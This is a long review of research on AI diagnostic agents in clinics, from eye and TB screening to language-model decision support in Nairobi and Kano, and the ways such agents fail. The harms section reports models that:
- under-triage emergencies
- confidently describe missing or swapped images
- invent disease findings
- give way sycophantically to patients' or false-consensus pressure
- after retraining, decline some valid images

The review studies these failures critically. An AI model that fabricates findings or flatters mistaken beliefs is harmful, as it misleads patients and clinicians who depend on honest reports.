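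A study at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, tested an OpenAI model on the records of actual emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a case in which the model correctly suspected that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the patient's illness. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). It used the text of the records, not images. The study is good evidence against the complaint that agents succeed only on tidy teaching cases, although the model's 12-point lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's 47. It does not resolve the point about the earlier doctor, because hospital staff had written the records.

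Researchers also choose cases that ended in a diagnosis, since otherwise they could not grade the answers. Everyone in MIRA's test had one of eight diseases. Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic with stomach pain and 50 of them have appendicitis. At MIRA's 98.6%, an agent would find 49. If it also diagnosed appendicitis in 1% of the other 950, it would send about 10 people for surgery they did not need. If it did so in 10%, it would send 95. We cannot tell from MIRA's results which rate is closer, because its test included nobody whose stomach pain would have passed by itself.

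Nori and colleagues admit the same problem. None of their journal cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so they "could not measure false positive rates". The emergency cases in the October version partly address this because they are more like the patients a hospital sees every day. MAI-DxO scored almost as well on them as on the journal cases, while the physicians' score rose from 36% (with references) on the journal cases to 47%. Rare diseases therefore seem to explain only part of the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians.

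A correct final diagnosis can also hide weak reasoning. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a test of 21 general-purpose models at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time on 29 standard cases, but they were poor at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand. A chatbot can recover from a bad list if it eventually receives every test result, but an agent uses the list to choose which tests to order, so it may never find a disease that the list omits. MAI-DxO's ranked list and built-in sceptic are attempts to fix this weakness.

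Memorization could also have inflated the scores. The records used to test MIRA are public, and its developers could not rule out that the underlying models had seen them in training. If they had, 88.9% probably overstates MIRA's accuracy on new cases. Memorization is less likely to explain the results of Nori and colleagues, who held back the 56 newest cases. The journal published most of these after the models' training had ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the rest.

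### The doctors in the comparison

In the first version of the MAI-DxO study, 21 physicians averaged 20% accuracy without being allowed to search the internet, open a textbook or ask a colleague. Nori and colleagues replied that the cases are available online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and that search engines now add AI summaries that might have hinted at it. This was a fair reason to restrict searching, but the restrictions made the headline comparison with doctors misleading, because few doctors would work on a baffling case without any of these resources.

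In the October version, the physicians' score rose from 22% to 36% when they could use references, which reduced MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47. The lack of references therefore explains less than a quarter of the gap. Working without colleagues may explain more, but nobody has measured that, because Microsoft did not test specialists or teams.

The physicians were all generalists, and in practice a generalist would refer many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues answer that no single doctor could master every kind of case, and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a hospital's team. For a patient in Boston, the right comparison is surely the team, since a team would treat her, and MAI-DxO has not been shown to be better than a good hospital.

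For a patient with no specialist, a generalist is a reasonable comparison and may even be a demanding one, since the alternative is often a nurse. But then the agent should have only the equipment that the nurse has. In the 2025 study, ordinary language models that ordered few tests got 30% to 50% of the cases right. Those that reached 70% to 79% ordered $4,000 to $7,900 worth of tests per patient, at American prices. MAI-DxO reached almost 80% for about $2,400, but its accuracy also fell as the researchers cut its budget. The agent could use a Boston hospital's laboratory and scanners but was compared with doctors who had no specialists to call, and few patients live where both conditions hold.

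The specialists in MIRA's comparison worked in the German emergency system, but the team judged them on records from an American dataset. Some of their choices may therefore have reflected German practice more than poor judgement. There were also only four specialists, so one unusually weak or strong doctor could have shifted the average by several points.

### What the results establish

Research groups in Dresden and Boston and at Google, Microsoft, Doctronic and Wharton used different language models, cases and scoring methods. Each group found that its system did at least as well as most of the people it was compared with. Each study has a flaw that could have made its system look better than it was, but no single flaw is both common to all of them and large enough to explain the whole pattern. A lack of medical knowledge is therefore no longer a good general argument against autonomous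 agents.

The June studies also used models that were old by the time the studies appeared. MIRA used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE's main study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher on the same cases, but the simulated patients would be no more realistic.

The developers do not propose full autonomy. Jakob Kather, who led the work on MIRA, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and says that "ultimate responsibility will always remain with the physicians". AMIE's developers call it "not ready for real-world translation". Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. That kind of trial is justified because the simulations make it likely enough that patients would benefit, and because a doctor would still be there to catch mistakes.

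The evidence that an agent could help the woman in the rural clinic is stronger for some steps than for others. An agent could probably ask her sensible questions and, given MIRA's prescribing record, choose a suitable antibiotic once it knew about the warfarin. It is less certain that an agent could diagnose her pneumonia, because MIRA did worst on that disease even with a radiologist's report. Without a report, the agent would have to read the X-ray itself. The main evidence that an agent can do that while managing the rest of a patient's care comes from four virtual patients in a training program.

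## What happened when such systems were used in working clinics

Since 2018, software has made diagnostic decisions about real patients without a clinician's approval, but only on narrow questions such as whether someone with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. Systems built on language models came to clinics later and cover far more of medicine, but in nearly every study of them a clinician still made the decision.

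### Eye screening since 2018

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and this damage can cause blindness if untreated. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for this damage and decides whether to refer the patient. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

The authorisation rested partly on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist centre's grades of those pictures served as the reference. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had disease serious enough to refer,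 and the program found 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. It identified all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the clinic staff's photographs and to a less selected group of patients. The reference standard was also stricter, because the specialist centre's images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the program's, so some of the ten-point drop reflects a harder test rather than worse performance.

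The program also rejected the photographs of 33 patients as too poor to read, and ten of those patients had the disease. The program has found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%, if a clinic does nothing for those 33 patients, and the figure rises to 88% if the clinic refers them all. Cataracts often cloud the photographs, so a district with few eye surgeons and many people with untreated cataracts would probably get more rejected photographs and have fewer places to send the patients.

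The technology is now an established product. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reported on a third system, AEYE-DS, after three studies with more than 1,200 patients. Most of its authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

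This is the best precedent for letting software decide alone, but the decision is small. The program examines one kind of picture for one disease, and it can only refer patients or clear them. In the 2018 trial, it did not flag six of the 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma, a different eye disease, because it was not designed to detect it.

### From a photograph to a treatment

Screening people during a clinic visit greatly increases the number who get an eye examination. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to an AI examination during a diabetes appointment or to a referral with extra education. Everyone in the AI group had the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months. The size of the gap is not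 surprising, since the AI group did not have to go elsewhere to be examined. Taking pictures in the clinic for a specialist to read remotely might also have closed much of the gap, but the trial did not include that option.

The program flagged 25 of the 81 people in the AI group, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye clinician within six months. A retina specialist's review of the images implies that about 15 of the 25 were false alarms.

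Even so, 64% is high compared with the earlier programmes that Wolf and colleagues cite, in which a remote reader sent the result later and only 5% to 30% of the patients who needed follow-up received it. Patients seem more likely to act on a result they hear while they are still in the clinic. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that tested this. The AI flagged 275 of 827 patients. Of those who heard the AI result at once, 51.5% attended the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade their images.

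This is a real advantage of autonomous software over a remote specialist, but nearly half of the Rwandan patients who got an immediate answer still did not attend. Their attendance was about twice the 26% needed for the agent in the earlier worked example to improve on the existing service. Even then, patients who attend can be treated only if the hospital has the laser or the drug and they can pay for it.

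In Bangladesh, where a specialist was present, the AI saved time without a visible increase in treatment. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues studied an eye clinic with three specialists and more patients than they could see (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 patients with diabetes had the AI examination. On 51 randomly chosen days, the clinic sent home the patients the AI cleared, and on 54 other days everyone saw a specialist. On the days when it sent cleared patients home, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 it completed on the other days.

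The specialists saw diabetic patients at the same rate on days with and without the AI, about 1.12 an hour. The whole gain came from the 331 patients who got an answer from the AI examination and then left. At the program's measured accuracy in Bangladesh (93.9% sensitivity and 84% specificity), about five of those 331 probably had disease that needed a specialist. There was no sign that more patients got treatment. The clinic scheduled 0.61 eye treatments a day on the AI days and 0.70 on the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

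### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis programmes often have X-ray machines in places with nobody to read the films. Since 2021, WHO has recommended that software may replace human readers in screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. WHO kept it in a 2025 guideline and approved six products that June, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

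The program gives each film a score, and the health service sets the threshold above which a patient gets a laboratory test. So a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary test rather than months of unnecessary drugs. A film that scores below the threshold may never be looked at again.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports that its reviewers could not combine the accuracy results into one figure for all products and settings. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the software's value depends on the threshold, the clinic's workflow and the capacity for confirmatory testing, as well as accuracy.

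When laboratory tests are limited, a less sensitive setting can find more tuberculosis because the laboratory can test a larger share of the people flagged. Suppose a district X-rays 10,000 people, 50 of whom have tuberculosis, and can afford 1,000 laboratory tests. At a low threshold, the program has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so it flags 45 people with the disease and 1,990 without it. The district can test only about half of them and finds around 22 cases. At a higher threshold, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the program flags 40 people with the disease and 995 without it. The district can test almost all of them and finds about 39 cases.

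### A second opinion in Nairobi

The largest field studies of a language model in medicine come from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without a doctor after three years of training and an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to an OpenAI model during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice. This makes the tool decision support, which is A1 on Liu and Liu's scale.

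*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

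A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital, a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated failure rate was lower in the AI group, but plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

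The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and treatment failed for so few patients in either group that a smaller effect was hard to detect. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went into hospital. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events.

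Reviewers of the notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the average saving on antibiotics.

Supporters of autonomy could argue that patients did not benefit because the officers often did not follow the advice, and that an agent that carried out its own advice would avoid this problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 19.5%. The experts judged the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases.

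An autonomous agent would also carry out its bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of AI Consult. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). The officers kept 48 of those recommendations out of the final record and adopted the other 67 at least in part, though follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. In the later trial, officers also passed over much good advice. Neither study had a group in which the model's advice took effect automatically, so neither can show whether patients lose more when officers ignore good advice or when no one stops bad advice.

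Sometimes the advice helps only because a person is there to act on it. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. She heard the abnormal sound with a stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. An agent on a tablet could have asked for that examination, but someone would still have had to recognise the sound.

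### The patient and the written record in Kano

Both Nairobi studies judged the quality of care largely from notes, and a tool that improves notes may not improve care by as much. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study designed to separate better care from better notes. At two clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined each patient independently and gave all the treatment. The same physician later compared the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

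The health workers said the model's feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed the prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 selected patients also preferred the revised plans, and the share of plans in which they found errors was about 16 percentage points lower after revision. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by less than one percentage point, a difference well within chance.

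The academics may have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and their greater training may have given them a better sense of the long-term danger. But the physicians in the clinic may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking more tablets. Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. After the feedback, the workers ordered fewer malaria tests for people who did not have malaria, but they ordered more urine and anaemia tests that came back negative, and they detected no more cases of any of the three conditions.

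The model's advice suffered partly because it received only what the health worker had written. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'. The result strengthens the doubts about tests such as MIRA's, which relied on written records, but an autonomous agent that took the patient's history itself might do better.

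### AMIE with a physician watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, the Google system that did well with actors, with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston in 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinic's doctor or nurse practitioner then saw the patient and decided what to do.

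A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was distressed or at risk. No physician had to stop one, but they added remarks three times, once to correct AMIE after it said that a past operation was still to come.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases that the researchers could analyse, and its first choice matched it in 56%. Blinded reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cheaper. AMIE had no examination findings or test results to work from. But the clinicians could read its suggestions before the visit, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from clinicians accepting AMIE's first choice.

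The patients were also easier than many that an agent would see when working alone. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. Participants had to have English as their primary language, a single complaint and a computer, since the study did not allow mobile phones. It excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, and its patients tended to be younger than the clinic's usual ones. The study is good evidence that AMIE can question cooperative patients safely under supervision, but much weaker evidence that it can do so with older, frightened patients who have several illnesses and only a borrowed phone.

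### What differs between clinics

Distribution shift is a difference in patients, equipment or conditions between a system's testing and its use. The studies contain many examples, some of which have nothing to do with medical knowledge.

Google had tried eye screening in Thailand several years earlier. Emma Beede and colleagues at the company reported in 2020 that the program rejected about a fifth of the photographs from 11 clinics, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were too bright. Patients with rejected photographs might have to travel to a specialist even when the nurse saw nothing wrong. The American trial of IDx-DR had lost only 4% of patients because of unusable photographs. Slow internet connections also delayed results in Thailand. Delays occurred at a better-equipped site in Boston too, where AMIE had become so slow after 50 conversations that the researchers replaced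 its language model with a smaller one.

Switching to a cheaper camera can require new testing. The maker of IDx-DR wanted to use a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. To do so, it adapted the software and ran another study at eight American sites, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. A rural clinic that used whatever camera it could afford would be relying on an untested combination of camera and software.

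The meaning of a correct measurement can depend on where it was taken. Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air contains less oxygen, and Agweyu and colleagues found that the model had wrongly flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal. It also misread "FGC", which the officer had used for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. A clinical officer can dismiss that mistake, but an agent acting alone might record it and use it in later decisions.

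The prevalence of a disease also varies with place and season. In Kano, health workers wanted to test 54% of patients for malaria, but 2.6% of patients had both symptoms and a positive test. The study ran from late January to May. A feverish patient in the same clinic during the rainy season could have a much higher chance of malaria, so a decision that was sensible in March might be dangerous in September.

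Language seems to be a smaller obstacle than many people feared, at least for written questions. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026) tested models on questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. According to CHW Central (2026), the models generally gave better answers than local clinicians and did only slightly worse in the local language. But a patient describing chest pain in her own words, perhaps in a dialect the speech software handles badly, is harder to understand than a health worker asking a clinical question.

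Developers can fix some of these problems. Penda put Kenyan guidelines and local context into its model's instructions, and the reviewers of the 2024 records judged 99% of the model's advice to be in line with local guidelines. But developers cannot fix drug shortages, and Kenyan clinicians in an earlier study lost confidence in AI tools that suggested drugs they could not get. A clinical officer can choose a substitute, but a patient whose only prescriber is an agent may go home without any medicine unless the agent has an up-to-date stock list.

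The referral chain is the hardest part to repair with software. In Kano, the health workers said they would normally send 77% of the study's patients to a physician, which was possible because both clinics had access to one. If an agent in a remote district referred patients at the same rate, many could not make the journey, and the agent would do little to relieve the shortage.

### Better diagnosis and better health

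The table shows who made the decisions in the main studies and whether anyone measured what happened to the patients.

| Study | Who decided | Main measure | Effect on patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abràmoff and colleagues, United States | Software | Accuracy | Not measured |
| Wolf and colleagues, United States | Software, then an eye clinician for those referred | Completed eye examinations | Not measured |
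| Abramoff and colleagues, Bangladesh | Software cleared some patients, specialists saw the rest | Completed visits per specialist hour | Not measured, but no increase in treatments scheduled |
| Korom and colleagues, Nairobi | Clinical officer | Errors in the notes | No clear difference in patients' own reports |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Nairobi trial | Clinical officer | Treatment failure within 14 days | No clear difference |
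| Abaluck and colleagues, Kano | Physician | Quality of the care plan | None possible, because the model's advice never reached the patient |
| Brodeur and colleagues, Boston | Clinic's own doctor or nurse practitioner | Safety and quality of the conversation | Not measured |

Only the Nairobi trial had patients' health as its main outcome, and it found no clear benefit. Eye-screening trials have less need to measure health directly, because there is already good evidence that early detection and treatment of diabetic eye disease prevent blindness. Showing that more patients reach treatment would be mostly enough. The Bangladesh trial did not show this, and the American and Rwandan trials measured attendance, not treatment.

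General primary care has no such shortcut. About 98% of patients in the Nairobi trial avoided treatment failure with or without AI, since most coughs and fevers get better whatever the clinician decides. The patients who could gain most from a better diagnosis, such as those with high blood pressure, would not show the benefit within two weeks. A separate analysis of high blood pressure found no clear difference in how often officers diagnosed it or started treatment. Even a longer follow-up might therefore have found no benefit, because the tool may not have changed these patients' care.

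### The untested case

No published study has tested a multimodal agent that treats patients by itself where specialists are absent. The systems that have made decisions on their own in clinics, for eye disease and tuberculosis, each read one kind of image and do not treat patients. Systems with broader medical knowledge have had a clinician between them and the patient, as Utah's prescription refill agent still did in its first published results.

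Researchers have been cautious for good reason. In Kano, they did not let even the health workers' revised plans affect treatment. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record consultations between community health workers and patients in Rwanda and run a model on the transcripts, again without affecting care. The study could show whether the model would have referred the right people, but not whether they would have gone, or whether patients would have told a machine what they told a health worker who is also a neighbour.

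Penda's clinics may be the closest available setting for the missing trial, since they already treat patients without a doctor present. But they are urban and well organised, with regular audits, and their officers can examine patients and prescribe. Even a successful trial of an autonomous agent there would not show what would happen in a village clinic where the only staff member has a few months of training and nobody at the nearest hospital answers the phone.

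## How the agents can harm patients

No one has run a trial that could show how many patients an autonomous agent harms. The evidence comes from tests of the parts such an agent would contain, mainly chatbots that advise how urgently a patient needs care and language models that read images. Most of these tests used written or recorded cases, and developers have since replaced many of the models. The tests are therefore better evidence of how an agent can fail than of how often it would.

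### Emergencies judged too mild

Under-triage means judging a case less urgent than it is. A language model may list the danger signs correctly and still under-triage a patient, because in some emergencies the danger lies in how fast the illness is worsening. For example, a man with an asthma attack can speak in full sentences shortly before his breathing fails.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health chatbot on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In one asthma case, it recognised a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then explained it away. It never recommended such a delay in 128 responses about stroke,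 meningitis and two other textbook emergencies.

The headline rate of 52% is unreliable. All 64 responses came from four cases of two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on the same four cases. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original multiple-choice format, 50% when they answered a patient's message in prose, and 21% when they answered that message with a single letter. Every prose answer counted as a miss still advised seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day, and many told the patient to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high.

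This is a good defence of chatbots but a weaker one of autonomous agents. An agent has to turn its advice into an action, such as calling an ambulance or booking an appointment for tomorrow, so it cannot leave the decision conditional for long. Telling a patient to go to hospital if her blood sugar is high also assumes that she has a meter and a hospital within reach.

More recent models recognise most clear emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in Chinese in August 2026. Each model assessed 50 cases, half of them emergencies, three times. The models caught 93% to 100% of the emergencies and gave the same level of urgency all three times in 78% to 96% of cases. However, 3.1% of the 900 answers contained a dangerous error, such as advice that could delay care.

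Irrelevant information can also switch off a safeguard. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a patient with suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, it showed a crisis-line message in all 16 responses. After they added normal laboratory results to the same case, the message appeared in none.

### Answers that do not depend on the image

A model that answers questions about X-rays can often guess from the wording, because people tend to ask about a finding when there is one. Training rewards a right answer whether the model saw the finding or guessed it. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, add that the training examples contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer. When an image is missing or mismatched, the model responds as if it had received the most likely image for the question.

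*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by asking about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, and some newer versions did so more often than older ones. If an X-ray failed to upload in a rural clinic, an agent might report on it anyway.

Swapping the image is a stricter test than removing it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with those of other patients for whom the right answer was the opposite. Four of the systems did use the image, but after the swap even they repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. Another answered "yes" to every question. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored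 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. These were openly available models, which tend to perform worse than the best commercial ones.

An agent can score well on a chest X-ray test without being able to read an X-ray. Asadi and colleagues trained a small model on the questions from one such test with all the images removed, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

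Ahmed and colleagues retrained models to decline when the image was blank or wrong, which cut the rate of unsupported answers from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. But the retraining also led one model to decline about 3.5% to 25% of valid images across four training runs. A hospital can pass those images to a radiologist, but in a village a refusal may mean that nobody reads the X-ray.

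### Poor images and invented findings

A model can also offer a diagnosis when the image lacks the evidence for one. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took brain scans and removed the slices that showed the tumour. Gemini 2.5 Pro still named a type of tumour in 59% of one group of scans, and MedGemma-27B, a medical model, did so in 76%. A neuroradiologist who checked 30 of the altered scans answered "unsure" every time.

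Blurred and distorted images cause similar problems. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) found that models, mostly from 2024, flagged only 12% to 19% of scans that were too distorted to read. Google's eye-screening program in Thailand instead rejected many photographs, which was inconvenient but safer than guessing.

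Better instructions can reduce the guessing. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), MedGemma-4B diagnosed 88% of skin photographs in which researchers had covered the lesion. When asked to describe the image before deciding, it declined to diagnose 72% of them. But in November, *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) still found that most of the models it tested did not treat the loss of a valid image as a reason to decline.

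When models invent medical findings, they tend to invent disease. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images that did not exist, and it named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or declined. Heart attack and melanoma were among its most common answers. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this happens because images enter training collections when they show something noteworthy. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, named medical chatbots the top health technology hazard of 2026, partly because they invent body parts and recommend unnecessary tests, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

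Omissions are harder to notice than inventions. If an agent explains what an antibiotic does but leaves out its interaction with warfarin, the patient has no reason to suspect anything is missing, as *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out.

### What the patient leaves out

A patient may leave out the most important fact because she does not know it matters. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes an Oxford-led trial that measured how much accuracy chatbots can lose this way. Nearly 1,300 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios with one of three chatbots or with their usual sources, such as a search engine. The models identified the condition in 94.5% of cases when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in only about a third. These people chose the right course of action about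 45% of the time, no better than the comparison group, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*.

According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading answers. The participants were acting out written scenarios, so people with real symptoms might describe them better, or worse if they are afraid.

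An agent that leads the conversation can recover some of what is lost. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of an agent. The four that drew out more information before concluding were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. In 517 conversations, the agents' lists of five possible diagnoses also included the right one more often than lists by clinicians who read the same conversations.

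That is good evidence for agents that ask questions. But the clinicians could not ask their own questions, and the diagnosis counted as correct was whatever the participant later reported. An agent that prescribes also has to choose one diagnosis from the five. Asking more questions does not necessarily make an agent safer, either. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared structured agents with a plain chatbot. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive but found safety similarly high in both.

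### Agreeing with a mistaken belief

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. A patient who is sure that his chest pain is indigestion may therefore push an agent towards the same view. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, the share of responses in which the recommended urgency changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a relative or friend had offered reassurance. Nearly all the changed advice stayed within the range physicians considered acceptable, and the effect was not significant in clear cases.

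Stronger pressure had a much larger effect in *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), which used 60 Italian medical exam questions with images. The researchers overturned 94% of the original answers by falsely claiming a consensus for another answer, and 62.5% by only expressing doubt. Of the 100 changes they classified, 99 made the answer worse. Patients seldom falsely claim a medical consensus, but many arrive with a firm opinion from their family or the internet.

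Newer models may resist mild pressure better. Some of the cases that Cai and colleagues used in August included false reassurance from relatives, and the models still caught nearly all the emergencies.

### Errors passed from step to step

An agent usually treats its earlier results as facts in later steps. If one program misreads a dose on a photographed label, the interaction checker can work perfectly and still check the wrong dose. Bluethgen and colleagues list such error cascades among the main challenges for agents in radiology. If an agent takes five steps, each right 95% of the time, and no step corrects another, all five are right only 77% of the time.

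Real systems may do better, because a later test can contradict an earlier mistake, or worse, because one bad input can cause errors in several programs at once. Newer models make fewer errors at many single steps, but few studies have measured how often one error leads to others in clinical agents.

### Uneven accuracy between patients

A model learns least about the patients who appear least in its training data. That data may include too few rashes on dark skin, or too few heart attacks in young women, for the model to recognise them. It can also apply a rule to the wrong age group, for example by missing an alarming heart rate in an adult because the same rate is normal in a baby.

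There is little evidence on bias in current models. Ramaswamy and colleagues found under-triage in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. The result is compatible with anything from a gap of about 14 percentage points against Black patients to one of 8 points in their favour. Earlier studies found that patients' race and sex affected the responses of general-purpose models. The newer product may have improved on this, but the test was too small to show it.

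Results across languages are mixed. The models tested in Chinese did well, and others tested in Rwanda did only slightly worse in the local language. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found persistent under-triage of warning signs in simulated conversations, but these were all in Japanese, so the study cannot show whether the language was the cause.

### When the agent works alone

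*What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that patients have little basis for checking an agent's answer because they have no training in weighing one diagnosis against another. For the same reason, the FDA's August discussion paper treats software for patients as potentially riskier than software for professionals, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A nurse can notice that a patient looks too ill to go home, but she may not know when an agent has described an abnormal tracing as normal.

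Escalation also depends on somebody answering. An agent may correctly recognise that it can't handle a case and call the district hospital, but if the only doctor is operating or the phone line is down, the patient gets no more help than if the agent had missed the problem.

An agent used in many clinics can also repeat the same mistake in all of them. A doctor who always overlooks one sign harms only her own patients, and a colleague may catch the mistake. If an agent in 1,000 clinics overlooked that sign, and each clinic saw one such patient a month, it would make the mistake 12,000 times a year, even if it were more accurate than the doctor overall. A second opinion from the next clinic would help little, because the same agent is used there. But once somebody notices the pattern, a single correction can reach every clinic.

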